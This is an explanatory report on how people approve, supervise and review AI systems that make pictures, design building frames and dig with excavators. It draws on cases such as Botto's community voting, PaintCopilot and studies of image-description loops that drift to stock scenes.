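# Human oversight of AI systems that make art and design or build structures

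## The systems and the places where a person can intervene

Human oversight of an AI system means any arrangement that lets a person approve, watch, correct or stop what the system does. Software that only answers questions needs little oversight, since nothing happens until the reader acts on the answer. But AI systems now compose pictures over many steps, choose the columns and walls of buildings, and run earthmoving machines with nobody in the cab. Their users have to decide when a system needs a person's approval before it acts, how much it may do alone, and how to keep control of it while it works.

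Mistakes in construction have much more serious consequences than mistakes in art. An artist can delete a generated picture they dislike, but a contractor who has poured an undersized column has to break it out, if the error is noticed at all. Both fields use the terms "approval", "supervision" and "review", but a review of finished work that is good enough for a picture may come far too late for a column.

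### Terms

Samsami, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, describes a large language model (LLM), which is trained to continue text, as a statistical function that returns the most probable continuation of the passage it receives. It contains no database and looks nothing up. It can therefore produce a confident sentence about a clause in a building code without having consulted the clause, and an engineer cannot tell from the wording whether the sentence is correct.

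An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and reacting to what it observes. Many agents use an LLM to plan and choose actions, though an agent need not contain one. Samsami argues that whether the software is intelligent matters less for governance than what it has permission to read and write, because the permission to write determines how far an error can spread. An agent that drafts a memo gives advice, but if it can also enter a record in an asset register, people and other programs will rely on that entry.

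In this report, autonomy means the range of decisions a system makes and carries out without a person's consent to each. It differs from automation, which the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines as a device or system independently doing what a human used to do. A dishwasher, for example, is highly automated but has almost no autonomy.

A person can oversee an AI system's action before, during or after it. With prior approval, the system needs a person's consent before it acts. Under supervision, a person watches the system or is on call while it acts, and can intervene. In after-the-fact review, a person examines the result once the action is complete. Escalation, in which the system stops and hands a decision to a person, can connect any of these.

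### A picture, a frame and an excavation

*GenClaw* (2026) describes an agent that makes pictures by writing code. The user describes the picture and may supply reference images. The agent works out what the request involves, including background facts and geometry the user didn't state. It then writes a program, such as a vector drawing or a simple 3D script, that places objects, text and layers at definite coordinates. An off-the-shelf image model turns the program's rough image into a finished picture. Finally, either the user or a vision-language model (a model that reads images as well as text) checks the picture against the request. A check by the user is after-the-fact review, but if the model does the checking, no one has to look at anything between the request and the finished picture.

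In *reComposer* (2026), the person intervenes earlier. Its planning agent asks about the vague parts of a request and shows the assumptions it has made. This exchange produces a plan for the image, and the user can edit the plan's elements independently. Someone who wants a "softer" picture but doesn't know which visual properties to change can ask for that, and the agent revises several elements at once. This is close to prior approval, although the user's role is to shape a picture, not to prevent harm.

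*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents PE-Loop, an agent that sizes a building's structural frame. It starts from a site and either a written brief, a sketch or photographs. The site determines the building code and the gravity, wind and earthquake loads that apply. An LLM sets the initial number of cores and walls, the stiff parts that keep a tall building from swaying too far. A structural solver, a physics program that always gives the same answer to the same input, then checks whether columns of a given size satisfy the code. If no available column size works, the LLM proposes a change, such as an extra wall, and the search begins again. The run ends with either a design that passes the solver's checks or the verdict "ESCALATED", which means that the changes available to the agent were not enough. Nobody intervenes during the run. Jiang and colleagues score escalation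 as one possible test outcome, but on a real project an engineer would have to take over the design.

The excavator comes from Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company that fits earth-moving machines with sensors and a computer. Oitzman (2026) reports in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* that a site manager sets the initial plan, then a machine-learning model perceives the surroundings, plans the machine's motion and digs. The system monitors its progress and "calls home" if it gets stuck. What happens then is less clear, since the company's technology chief told Oitzman only that there is a process for it. Bedrock says it spent a year testing under human supervision before running excavators without operators. Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test* describes an earlier site in Phoenix where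 supervised machines loaded dump trucks that people drove.

Whether a check comes before or after an action depends on which action is meant. An engineer who checks PE-Loop's output reviews a finished calculation, but nothing has happened on the building site yet, so the same check can serve as prior approval for the concrete. The excavator decides as it digs, so the last natural moment for approval is the site manager's plan. Once digging starts, a person can supervise it or measure the hole afterwards.

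Escalation is meant to bring a person in only when the work needs one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, recommends it for highly uncertain settings, where people cannot fix the right checkpoints in advance. PE-Loop escalates after three unsuccessful rounds or when it has used all fifteen of its solver runs, and Bedrock's machine escalates when it stops making progress. Both triggers detect a system that is stuck, so they may not catch a frame calculated from a misread sketch or a trench that advances steadily in the wrong place. Tomašev and colleagues also note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are factually wrong, which is a reason not to let escalation replace the other forms of oversight.

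### Scales of automation

Engineers classified such arrangements long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how an operator and a computer should divide the work of controlling remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their ten-level scale became the standard, largely through the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table paraphrases that version, and its right-hand column adds the terms defined above.

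| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Decides |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Decides |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Decides |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person agrees | Prior approval |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time | Supervision, with a veto |
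| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | After-the-fact review |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Review if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Review at the computer's discretion |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | None |

Levels 5 and 6 are adjacent but differ greatly in practice. If the supervisor has stepped away from the screen, the work waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

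But a single number describes a whole system badly, so in their 2000 paper Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into four functions: taking in information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying it out. They give each function its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

Bedrock's excavator shows why the split is useful. Its sensors gather the information, its model interprets it, and the machine moves the bucket without help, so it is highly automated on three of the four functions. The fourth, selecting the action, is shared. The site manager decides what to dig, and the machine then chooses where the bucket cuts and how to swing. Press accounts call the excavator "fully autonomous", which is fair for the digging but not for the whole project. PE-Loop has nearly the opposite profile. It selects walls, cores and column sizes without anyone approving each choice, but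 it carries out nothing in the physical world. Averaging the four functions into one score might make the two systems look alike, and a supervisor who relied on that score would not know whether to watch a machine or check a drawing.

Troy Dahlin, an executive at the surveying-equipment maker Leica Geosystems, expects autonomy to reach building sites "function by function and machine by machine", as he writes in Construction Equipment's *How Close Is Construction to Fully Autonomous Jobsites?*.

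A person does not necessarily lose control with each step up the ladder. In reComposer, software drafts the plan and produces the image, but the user can edit the plan and so has more places to steer than a text request alone would give. The ladder's implication that each step up reduces control fits supervisory jobs better. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs in which operators have very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. These operators keep formal control of the system but get little practice in exercising that control.

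### Undoing an error, and testing a result

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that affect how freely a person can delegate it. Of these, reversibility and verifiability differ most between making pictures and constructing buildings.

Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo the effects of a task. Drafting an email is reversible but sending it is not, and Tomašev and colleagues want stricter arrangements for liability and authority around the sending. Jiang and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a faulty program, which a programmer can revert and regenerate within seconds, and a building, which nobody can redo that way. A building's design is still reversible, since PE-Loop's output is a file that is as easy to discard as a picture until somebody builds from it. An image becomes harder to take back once it is published, because copies may then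 circulate that the artist cannot recall. An excavator's work has no draft stage. Its operator can push soil back into a trench, but nobody can undo an injury, and Bedrock's technology chief names the people and water trucks moving around the machine as the company's main concern.

Verifiability is how difficult and costly it is to check an outcome. In structural work, much of the checking is arithmetic. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a design system that applies, among other limits, a maximum sag of 1/250 of the span for a simply supported beam, which rests on a support at each end. A ten-metre beam may therefore sag by up to 40 millimetres, and the check compares the solver's figure with that limit.

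The same work identifies three places where errors can still enter: the software that connects the LLM to the solver, the LLM's reading of the parameters, and the comparison with the code. It prescribes regression tests for the connecting software, in which results for simple beams must fall within 1 percent of the textbook solution. A misread parameter is harder to spot because the solver still works correctly. If the LLM enters a span of eight metres where the drawing shows ten, the solver will give correct results for an eight-metre beam.

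A program can check the spelling on a shop sign in a picture or count the figures in a crowd, but no calculation settles whether the picture is any good. Tomašev and colleagues treat this subjectivity as a separate characteristic. Their example is designing a compelling logo, where a person has to supply the values and then respond to successive attempts. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) points out that even when a defect is visible, it may not be clear which region, layer, object or earlier operation should change.

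Earthwork falls between the two. A surveyor can measure the depth of a cut to the centimetre. But for compaction, the pressing of soil until it will bear a load, operators still interpret the readings and often make an educated guess based on years of experience with soil and rock, according to Dahlin.

Together, the two properties help identify where a person is needed. Reviewing an unpublished picture late does little harm, but only a human viewer can judge its quality. A program can do much of the checking for a structural design, provided that it does so before anyone builds and someone has confirmed the inputs. An excavator among workers is the hardest case, because it can do permanent harm and no calculation made beforehand covers everything that may drive or walk up to it.

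### How far construction firms have taken up AI

The usual figures for AI adoption in construction come from two surveys, both of which Samsami cites. The Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), a trade association, ran one with the software company Sage between 4 November and 15 December 2025 and received 951 responses. AGC's *Dampened Expectations* (2026) reports that 61 percent of respondents said their firms use AI or plan to increase investment in it, up from 44 percent a year earlier. The uses were mostly clerical, with 45 percent naming office and administrative work, 23 percent estimating, and 20 percent design or preconstruction.

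The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) surveyed more than 2,200 professionals worldwide in the first quarter of 2025. *Artificial intelligence in construction report* (Sawhney and Pitman, 2025) found that about 45 percent reported no AI in their organisations and 34 percent reported early pilots. Just under 12 percent reported regular use in specific processes, and fewer than 1 percent described AI as fully embedded.

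The totals differ mainly because the surveys asked different questions. AGC's 61 percent includes firms that only plan to spend more, and it counts uses such as a chatbot in the accounts office. RICS asked about AI on construction projects and sorted the answers by stage. The samples also differ, since AGC surveyed its own members, who are American contractors, while 48 percent of the RICS responses came from the UK and 10 percent from the Americas. AGC also asked its question most of a year later, in a period of rapid change.

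A newer RICS survey shows that AI use in construction is rising quickly. Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026), in *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026*, found that around two-thirds of construction respondents used AI in some part of their work in the first quarter of 2026, with 39 percent running pilots and 19 percent reporting regular use. They put the previous year's share at just over half, but the categories in the 2025 report add up to a little under half, so the size of the rise is approximate. A fourth survey, a global poll of 1,000 professionals by the software vendor Bluebeam, found much lower use, with only 27 percent using AI in their operations, as the American Society of Civil Engineers reported in December 2025 (ASCE, 2025).

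None of these percentages distinguishes a tool that drafts letters from an agent that acts without approval. Dahlin estimates that "perhaps 5 percent" of the jobsite is autonomous today, but he gives no supporting data.

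## What autonomy means for a system that makes art

The word "autonomous" is used as loosely in art as it is in construction. Botto is an AI system that has sold digital pictures since 2021, and its documentation calls it "a fully autonomous artist". *This artist has made millions of dollars. And it’s not even human* (Chung and Holland, 2026) reports that its sales exceed $6 million, but also that thousands of people vote on which picture goes to auction each week. Both accounts can be right, because they concern different decisions.

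### Four decisions

Making and releasing a work of art involves deciding what to make, how to make it, which result to keep, and when to show or sell it. Different people often make these decisions. A client may choose the subject of a portrait, and a picture editor may choose among a photographer's exposures. An AI system can also make only some of them. Someone who asks an image generator for a heron at dusk chooses the subject, leaves most of the execution to the model, and then decides whether to keep the picture and whether to publish it.

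Systems that choose their own subjects are older than today's language models. The essay *Autonomous Artists, Agency, and Intent*, by a builder of painting machines, describes one called ARTonomous that has selected its own content since 2005. In its early years it searched news sites for trending topics and painted them.

### When image-making counts as agentic

The survey *Agentic Artifact Creation*, which covers 230 systems available by August 2026, gives a definition based mainly on how a work is made. To meet it, an AI system must build or revise the work itself, keep track of the work's state from one decision to the next, and change what it does later in response to at least one observation made along the way. The observation might change what the system does next, which part it revises or whether it stops.

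The survey describes this as a loop. At step *t* the system has a task *T*, the current state of the work *R<sub>t</sub>* and feedback *f<sub>t</sub>*. It uses a rule or model, π, to choose an action from these, *a<sub>t</sub>* = π(*T*, *R<sub>t</sub>*, *f<sub>t</sub>*). The action updates the work to *R<sub>t+1</sub>* = *U*(*R<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*). A check then compares an observation of the new state, *o<sub>t+1</sub>*, with the task and produces new feedback, *f<sub>t+1</sub>* = *V*(*T*, *R<sub>t+1</sub>*, *o<sub>t+1</sub>*). The loop repeats until the work passes the check or the system abandons the task.

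A single-prompt image generator does not meet this definition. It may take many internal steps to turn random noise into a picture, but it follows a fixed schedule and does not change its plan based on how the half-finished picture looks. If the user dislikes the result and types a new prompt, the generator starts again from nothing, so it is the user who remembers the last attempt and redirects the work.

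Botto's *Creative Reasoning* describes a multi-step process, in use since July 2025, that meets the definition. Each session starts with a hypothesis, which may come from research on the current theme or from a few random words. The system generates an image and scores it on qualities such as composition, lighting and "meme potential". It also compares the image with the most similar ones in its archive and the votes they received. An agent uses the results to rewrite the prompt, and the cycle repeats until an image passes a "good enough" threshold or the session reaches its limit, typically ten images. Botto still makes most of its pictures by an older method, which its makers call "shotgun". This method generates images from prompts in bulk with no critique in between, so those images, like the heron, don't meet the definition.

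The definition does not cover who chose the subject or who releases the result. An agent that revises a picture ten times for a client is just as agentic as one without a client. A system can therefore be highly agentic and still leave people in charge of everything except the execution.

Decades earlier, Harold Cohen, the artist behind the drawing program AARON, argued in a passage quoted in *Autonomous Artists, Agency, and Intent* that feedback is part of any human art-making. If a computer can get feedback only through its user, he wrote, it is "a tool in no essential way different from any other tool". His standard is stricter than the survey's, which also counts systems that a person's comments redirect. In the essay's view, AARON already fits a current definition of an AI agent. But Cohen objected when people gave robots human names, because he thought the names misled others into attributing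 agency to the machines.

Simon Colton, who made a program called The Painting Fool, disagreed. He told the essay's author that such systems may be autonomous makers of artworks but are not artists, because they lack intent. This dispute matters much less for oversight than for what to call the system, since someone still has to decide whether an offensive picture goes on sale.

### Botto's weekly cycle

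The German artist Mario Klingemann designed Botto, and an online community called BottoDAO governs it. Members of a DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, make decisions by voting, and each member's voting power depends on how many of the organisation's digital tokens they hold. Chung and Holland count more than 28,000 members, of whom about 5,000 are active.

The week begins when software combines random words and phrases into prompts, adds the theme of the current thirteen-week period, and sends the prompts to several text-to-image models. According to Botto, the models produce up to 70,000 images a week. Chung and Holland give the same number per day, probably by mistake, since Yu and Wohl (2026) also use the weekly figure in *Who Chooses the Artwork?*. Output has grown quickly from the 4,000 images a week that Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein (2022) described in *Botto: A Decentralized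 Autonomous Artist*.

A "taste model", which Botto's makers train on past votes, then selects 350 images to show the community. At the top rate of production, voters see about one image in 200. The model estimates how likely each image is to win votes and selects images across a range of probabilities, not only the highest. It also includes some images unlike any shown before, to keep Botto's work from becoming too narrow. Any image-making loop carries this risk, which is greater when no people take part.

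The new images join a pool of 1,050. Members spend voting points to move pictures up or down a leaderboard, and they get more points if they have committed more tokens. At the end of the round the top picture leaves the pool as the week's work and the 349 lowest-scoring pictures drop out, which makes room for the next 350. Over the period from January to April 2026, Botto's *PERIOD #14* records 195,288 votes on 5,250 images, or about 37 votes per image. MannyBotto (2026), in *BIP-98*, proposed cutting the pool to 512 so that members would look at fewer pictures more closely. (MannyBotto is an account that puts numbered proposals to the community.)

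The winning picture then gets a machine-written title and description and becomes an NFT, a blockchain record that marks ownership of a digital item. Its auction runs from Wednesday to Friday.

Finally, the votes change what Botto makes next. Features of prompts that led to popular pictures become more likely to recur, and the taste model learns from every vote on every image. The training gives less weight to concentrated voting, so 500 votes from 500 people count for more than 2,000 votes from one person. Wealthy members therefore have more influence over which picture wins in a given week than over what Botto makes later. The training does not currently use the sale price.

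### Which decisions people hold in Botto

| Decision | Who or what makes it | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| What to make | Software, since the period that began in January 2026 | Override the theme |
| How to make it | Software | Change the models and the rules, but not an individual image |
| Which result to keep | Voters, from a machine-made shortlist, in twelve weeks of thirteen | Vote, except in the thirteenth week |
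| When to show or sell | People, through a fixed schedule and price rules | Change the rules, and accept or refuse later offers for unsold works |

People used to make more of these decisions. The community chose each theme from ten that an LLM proposed, until Botto's proposal BIP-89 handed that choice to the software. The software now writes three to five candidate themes, ranks them and explains its selection. The community can still override a theme if dissent is overwhelming, though the proposal sets no figure for this, and the core team can override one that endangers the brand. This resembles level 6 on the scale of automation, where the computer goes ahead unless someone objects.

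Members also used to pick each picture's description from five to ten drafts, because early language models sometimes produced foul language. In *BIP-76*, MannyBotto (2025) argued that the models had become reliable enough to make this safeguard unnecessary, and every token cast supported the change. Proposals about money have met more resistance. Botto's *BIP-78* (2025) would have put some funds in a wallet that an AI agent would later control, and 73.8 percent of the tokens cast were against it. The proposal also covered other uses of the treasury, so the result does not show what members thought of the wallet.

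The community also sets the terms of sale. The software now chooses the subject, but it has no control over the price. *BIP-93*, by MannyBotto, proposed a minimum auction price of 1 Ether, then about $2,000. The reserve price rises by 0.1 Ether after a sale and falls by 0.1 after a failed auction, but never below the minimum. The proposal passed in March 2026 with 51.2 percent.

It is harder to say who controls how the images look. Botto's rules forbid direct human interference in making them, so Klingemann cannot retouch a picture. But he is the only person who works on the AI code. He adjusts how the votes feed into training, and since 2024 he has been able to add new models and prompting techniques within limits set by the community. A new image model may change how thousands of pictures look at once.

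### Curation as a form of control

Curation means choosing which of a system's outputs count as finished works. In Botto, people review pictures after the system makes them and approve sales in advance, since nothing goes to auction in an ordinary week until they have voted. Curation suits a system that can make 70,000 pictures and discard nearly all of them with little loss.

But Yu and Wohl describe agency in Botto as "distributed but asymmetrical", because the community influences its direction while the taste model chooses which images the community votes on. They also note that outsiders can inspect the votes on Botto's rules but not the weekly votes on its art, and that Botto has not fully disclosed how the taste model scores images. Their account relies on Botto's own documentation, so it is better evidence of how the rules distribute power than of how members use that power.

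Members also cannot ask for a change to a picture they nearly like. They can only vote and wait for the training to have an effect. Because the highest-scoring picture goes to auction each week, members can choose which picture Botto releases but cannot choose to release none.

According to Botto, voting stops in the thirteenth week of each period and there is no auction. The taste model searches the millions of images made since the project began and selects the one that best fits the period's twelve earlier works. Nobody approves the picture it selects, but people's preferences still affect the outcome because they chose those twelve works and their past votes trained the model.

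The community may extend this arrangement. *BIP-96*, a proposal by MannyBotto that passed unanimously in May 2026, calls for the software to name its own choice each week from the top twenty pictures, with a short rationale, for one full period. The voters' choice would still go to auction. This is a sensible way to test a hand-over, because members can compare the two choices before anything depends on the software's. The choices may differ. Verse reports that in an earlier Botto project, which evolved about 6,500 sketches made with code, only one of the software's top choices at first matched the community's selection for the final 22.

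### Sharing a painting stroke by stroke

Botto's voters judge finished pictures. *PaintCopilot* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a painting program that lets a person and an AI system share the work while the picture is unfinished. Many earlier neural painting systems started from a complete reference image and calculated the strokes that would reproduce it. PaintCopilot instead predicts what a painter might do next, without a fixed final image.

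The program represents a stroke as eight numbers, which give its horizontal and vertical position, pressure, size, angle and three colour values. A model called the Stroke Predictor takes the canvas and the fifty most recent strokes as input. Many different strokes could reasonably come next, so the model learns a range of possibilities through a method called flow matching. Each training step combines a list of random numbers *a*<sub>src</sub> with a stroke from the training data *a*<sub>tar</sub> to give a point between them, *a<sub>t</sub>* = (1 − *t*)*a*<sub>src</sub> + *t a*<sub>tar</sub>, where *t* runs from 0 to 1. At that point, the model learns to predict the direction from the random numbers to the stroke, *a*<sub>tar</sub> − *a*<sub>src</sub>. To paint, it starts with new random numbers and follows the predicted directions until it reaches a stroke, so different random numbers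 can lead to different strokes.

The program draws a stroke, reads the changed canvas and repeats until the artist resumes painting or the program reaches a preset number of strokes. Another model predicts the finished picture and updates its prediction after every stroke. The program nudges the AI's strokes towards this prediction, which the artist can see and replace with a reference image.

Artists can also use the AI for smaller jobs. Dynamic Brush adjusts a stroke they have just made, Optimize History adjusts earlier strokes, and Region Inpainting fills an area that they outline and label, such as an eye. Wen and colleagues interviewed four artists before settling on this design. Several wanted substantial help only after they had established a sketch or composition, and only when they asked for it.

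Ten people aged 23 to 28 then used the program for two weeks. Three were professional artists, and drawing experience ranged from none to 26 years. Each completed at least three paintings of their own choice, and the researchers collected interaction logs, screen recordings and interviews.

The participants changed how much they left to the AI as they worked. In the early stage of a painting, nine of the ten mainly used Dynamic Brush, which lets the artist position each stroke. By the late stage only four did, while three mainly filled regions and two used no AI help. When the program predicted that one participant's landscape was a portrait, the participant kept adding landscape details until the prediction changed. Three people never let the AI continue a painting by itself. Most of the others did not take over after a set number of strokes, and they often stepped in because of what the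 AI had painted. One stopped it after it had covered facial details, and another when it turned a sketch into large blurred patches of colour.

Wen and colleagues conclude that creative agency lies in "selective delegation", in which artists decide which choices to hand over and can take them back when those choices start to matter. On this view, designers should focus less on finding the right fixed amount of autonomy and more on letting the artist keep adjusting it. The artist then need not approve each stroke, because they can redirect the AI, confine it to one area, interrupt it or paint over what it has done.

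The study supports this argument only in part. Participants' accounts show that they adjusted the AI's role, and several linked their sense of authorship to having made the main decisions. But on a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.4 for control and 4.3 for ownership (a feeling of authorship, separate from copyright), both close to the midpoint and with wide variation. Five participants said they would probably or definitely use the program in their regular work, and three said they would not. The study also had no comparison group using a program that asked for approval of each stroke or could not be adjusted. Frequent interventions by participants could mean either that they felt in control or that the AI kept getting in their way. One participant found the program poorly suited to anime-style drawing, which needs clear contours, and complained that it did not always give the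 amount of help they wanted.

### Marks that cannot be painted over

The case against approving each stroke depends on mistakes being easy to repair. The participant whose facial details disappeared could restore them because the painting was a digital file. In watercolour or ink, they might have been lost permanently. Mistakes in oil are easier to fix because a painter can cover them with opaque paint, and the painting robot eDavid works by making marks, analysing them and adding more. A robot carving marble cannot put back what it removes. Wen and colleagues leave physical media to future work, so their study provides no evidence about such cases.

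An artist supervising a carving robot would have to stop it before a bad cut, but the participants in the study often stepped in because of something the AI had already painted. Approving every cut would solve this problem but would be very tedious, since even the portraits in PaintCopilot's training data contain 300 to 400 strokes each. It would be better to let the AI plan the whole sequence on a screen, where the artist can interrupt and revise it freely, and to require approval once, before carving starts. The artist would still need to watch the carving, because a simulation may not predict a crack in the block.

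Live work raises a similar difficulty even on a screen. At the Art Basel fair in Hong Kong in March 2026, Botto used two cameras to pick out a passer-by every two or three minutes, and changed a large digital picture according to how it read their expression. Chung and Holland describe the picture changing in real time, so the audience saw each change before anyone could vote on it. Klingemann joked that he was there to make sure Botto "doesn't offend anybody", but he laughed off a question about whether he had set any ground rules for its images.

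## What happens when image-making systems run without people

Botto's voters see only a small share of its pictures, but their votes keep influencing what the software makes next. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) studied what happens when nobody gives feedback. They connected two models in a loop. One drew a picture, the other described it, and the description became the prompt for the next picture. The pictures drifted from their original subjects to a small set of stock scenes. Hintze and colleagues concluded that creative AI needs continued human involvement to stay diverse. Their evidence for the drift is good, but they did not test whether human involvement would prevent it.

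### A loop that draws and describes

Stable Diffusion XL generated the pictures and LLaVA, a vision-language model, described them. Both models date from 2023. At each step, LLaVA received the latest picture and an instruction to describe it "in vivid, artistic terms" in no more than 50 words. It had no access to the original prompt or the earlier pictures, so any detail a description left out was lost unless a later picture happened to restore it.

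Hintze and colleagues wanted the starting prompts to differ as much as possible. They had a language model write one-sentence scenes of up to 30 words, inspired by random words. Over 2,000 rounds, a search program replaced the least distinctive sentence whenever a new one was more distinctive, which left 100 varied prompts. One described a Prime Minister studying strategy documents while trying to persuade the public to accept a fragile peace deal.

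Each prompt started seven runs of 100 steps, one at each of seven temperatures between 0.1 and 1.3, for a total of 700 runs. Temperature controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of words. The model gives each possible next word a score *z*, and the word's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. A word that scores one point higher than another is about 22,000 times as likely to appear at a temperature of 0.1, and about twice as likely at 1.3. The setting applied only to the describer. The pictures still varied at the lowest temperature because the generator starts each one from random noise.

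To measure drift, a program converted each description into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The cosine distance between two embeddings *u* and *v* depends on the angle between them:

*d*(*u*, *v*) = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Unrelated texts have a distance of about 1.

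### Where the runs ended

All the runs quickly moved away from their starting points. The distance from the start levelled off at around 0.85 at the lowest temperatures and approached 0.87 at the highest. The spread among the 100 starting prompts was 0.90, so the final descriptions were almost as unlike their own starting prompts as those prompts were unlike each other. Some loss was unavoidable because a picture cannot show some facts, such as that a peace deal is fragile.

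The distance between one description and the next settled after about 20 steps, at around 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones. It stayed above zero, so the details kept changing even after the type of scene had stabilised. In *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, Milton reproduces a news release from the publisher Cell Press describing the Prime Minister's run. The run began with a man in a suit superimposed on newsprint, had reached a classical library by the 34th picture, and ended in a luxurious sitting room with red sofas. In longer runs of up to 1,000 steps, the scene sometimes switched to another stock subject after several hundred steps, but Hintze and colleagues did not study these switches systematically.

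Hintze and colleagues then grouped the 700 final descriptions with k-means, a method that puts nearby embeddings together. K-means requires the user to choose the number of groups, so they used the "elbow method", which adds groups until another would barely improve the fit. This gave twelve groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors, city streets at night, and sports. They called the results "visual elevator music".

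The figure of twelve is a rough count, because k-means divides any collection into groups, even one with no natural gaps. When Hintze and colleagues analysed each temperature separately, they found between 14 and 20 groups, although the full set cannot contain fewer motifs than one of its parts. They interpret the lower total as evidence that runs at different temperatures ended on the same subjects, but it also shows how approximate the method is. Some groups, such as "natural landscapes and animals", are broad enough to include very different pictures, so the paper's claim that all runs reached "nearly identical visuals" is too strong. Still, the final pictures do repeat bridges, lonely trees and rooms with three tall windows, even though their prompts had nothing in common.

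### Describers and generators

Hintze and colleagues also paired four image generators with four describers and ran each of the sixteen combinations 40 times. The final pictures again fell into clusters of similar scenes, with slight differences between combinations.

The choice of describer accounted for 13.6 percent of the variance in how much the descriptions changed from step to step. The choice of generator accounted for 0.2 percent, which is indistinguishable from chance, and particular pairings accounted for 0.8 percent. The choice of models therefore did not account for about 85 percent of the variance. These figures measure the size of the changes, not their direction, so they do not show that the describer caused the lighthouses to appear.

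*Learning How To Ask* (2024) suggests that the drift occurs because the generator has to add details that the prompt leaves out. The next description includes these details, and the generator then treats them as part of the request. In one example, the prompt "a happy day" led to a wedding photo shoot and eventually to an ordinary walk in a garden, and every picture along the way fitted the original prompt.

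This does not explain why so many runs ended on the same scenes. In the news release that Milton reproduces, Hintze attributes this largely to the training data, which reflect what people choose to photograph. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training data.

### The missing comparison with people

In the same news release, Hintze and colleagues suggest that AI may make culture more uniform unless people stay involved. But none of the conditions in their experiment included a person. They inferred that people would help, and they have no estimate of how much difference a person would make or at which step.

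The loop also had no goal. Nobody instructed either model to preserve the subject, and nothing compared a new picture with the original request. Most practical systems make this comparison, and the definition of agentic image-making in the previous section requires feedback that refers to the task. An agent that reread the original prompt at every step might well have kept the Prime Minister in the picture. The experiment does not show what these models produce from a single prompt, which is how most people use them, although Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) presented the result as a finding about generative AI in general.

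People who pass material along a chain also change it in predictable ways, as Hintze and colleagues acknowledge. In the 1930s the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people reproduce stories and pictures from memory, each working from the previous person's version. The material became simpler and closer to what participants already expected. In a later experiment, people learned a mathematical relationship from the previous person's answers, and their answers drifted towards a rising straight line whatever the original relationship. Replacing LLaVA with a series of human describers might therefore change which scenes the runs end on without stopping the convergence. Hintze and colleagues suggest that the lack of interaction matters more, because people who can respond to each other's drawings keep more variety. They base this on earlier studies of human communication and did not test it in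 their own loop.

### Other loops and newer models

Whether a loop converges depends partly on the set-up and on what the researchers measure. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found no general convergence within 40 generations. It measured how similar the pictures within a run looked, so a run that produced a different lighthouse each time could count as unsettled by that measure but as settled for Hintze and colleagues. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) describes a model that turned horses into zebras and back 200 times, with no randomness. Its runs settled into stripes and textures that depended on the starting image, so repeated processing does not always remove the starting image's influence.

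Newer models drift too. In *Saying the Unsaid*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran five-round loops in which GPT-4o described images and DALL-E 3 generated them. Even when the prompt contained a single object, that object disappeared or turned into something else in 26.4 percent of cases. Of 400 pairs of objects, 246 did not survive all five rounds. Systems from OpenAI, StepFun and Qwen tended to lose the same pairs, with correlations of about 0.5. Different companies' models therefore share some biases, but five rounds are too few to show whether they end on the same scenes.

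Drift can also change who appears in the pictures. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) started loops from photographs and from prompts such as "a person feeling happy". The people in the pictures tended to become younger and, mainly in the loops about emotions, more often looked female. This kind of narrowing can reinforce stereotypes.

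The 2026 experiments with newer models differ in design from those of Hintze and colleagues. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison with human picture-making in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*. They recreated Picbreeder, a website where people "bred" pictures between 2008 and about 2016. Small neural networks drew the pictures. A user selected the ones they liked, the site produced mutated versions, and the user could eventually publish a picture for others to continue from. Earle and colleagues replaced the users with AI agents, mostly running Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave them no explicit objective beyond their own choices.

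The agents repeatedly published near-copies of the same picture. On a measure of visual variety, their collections scored 0.614, compared with 0.681 for the human archive and 0.612 for a program that chose at random, though the agents produced more recognisable objects than the random program. Unlike in the Hintze experiment, a model judged the pictures at every step, but this did not prevent repetition. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor and developed what Earle and colleagues call "deeper perfectionist fixations".

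Two changes to the software increased visual variety. Making a quarter of the selections at random raised it to 0.638, and using 1,000 different personality descriptions for the agents raised it to 0.665. The personalities also brought the variety of subjects up to the human level, but 10 to 20 percent of the pictures in these collections were uninterpretable patterns. The success of the personalities suggests that part of the human advantage came from having many different users, which one person supervising one agent would not provide. The comparison with humans is imperfect because the human archive is a historical record and not part of a controlled experiment.

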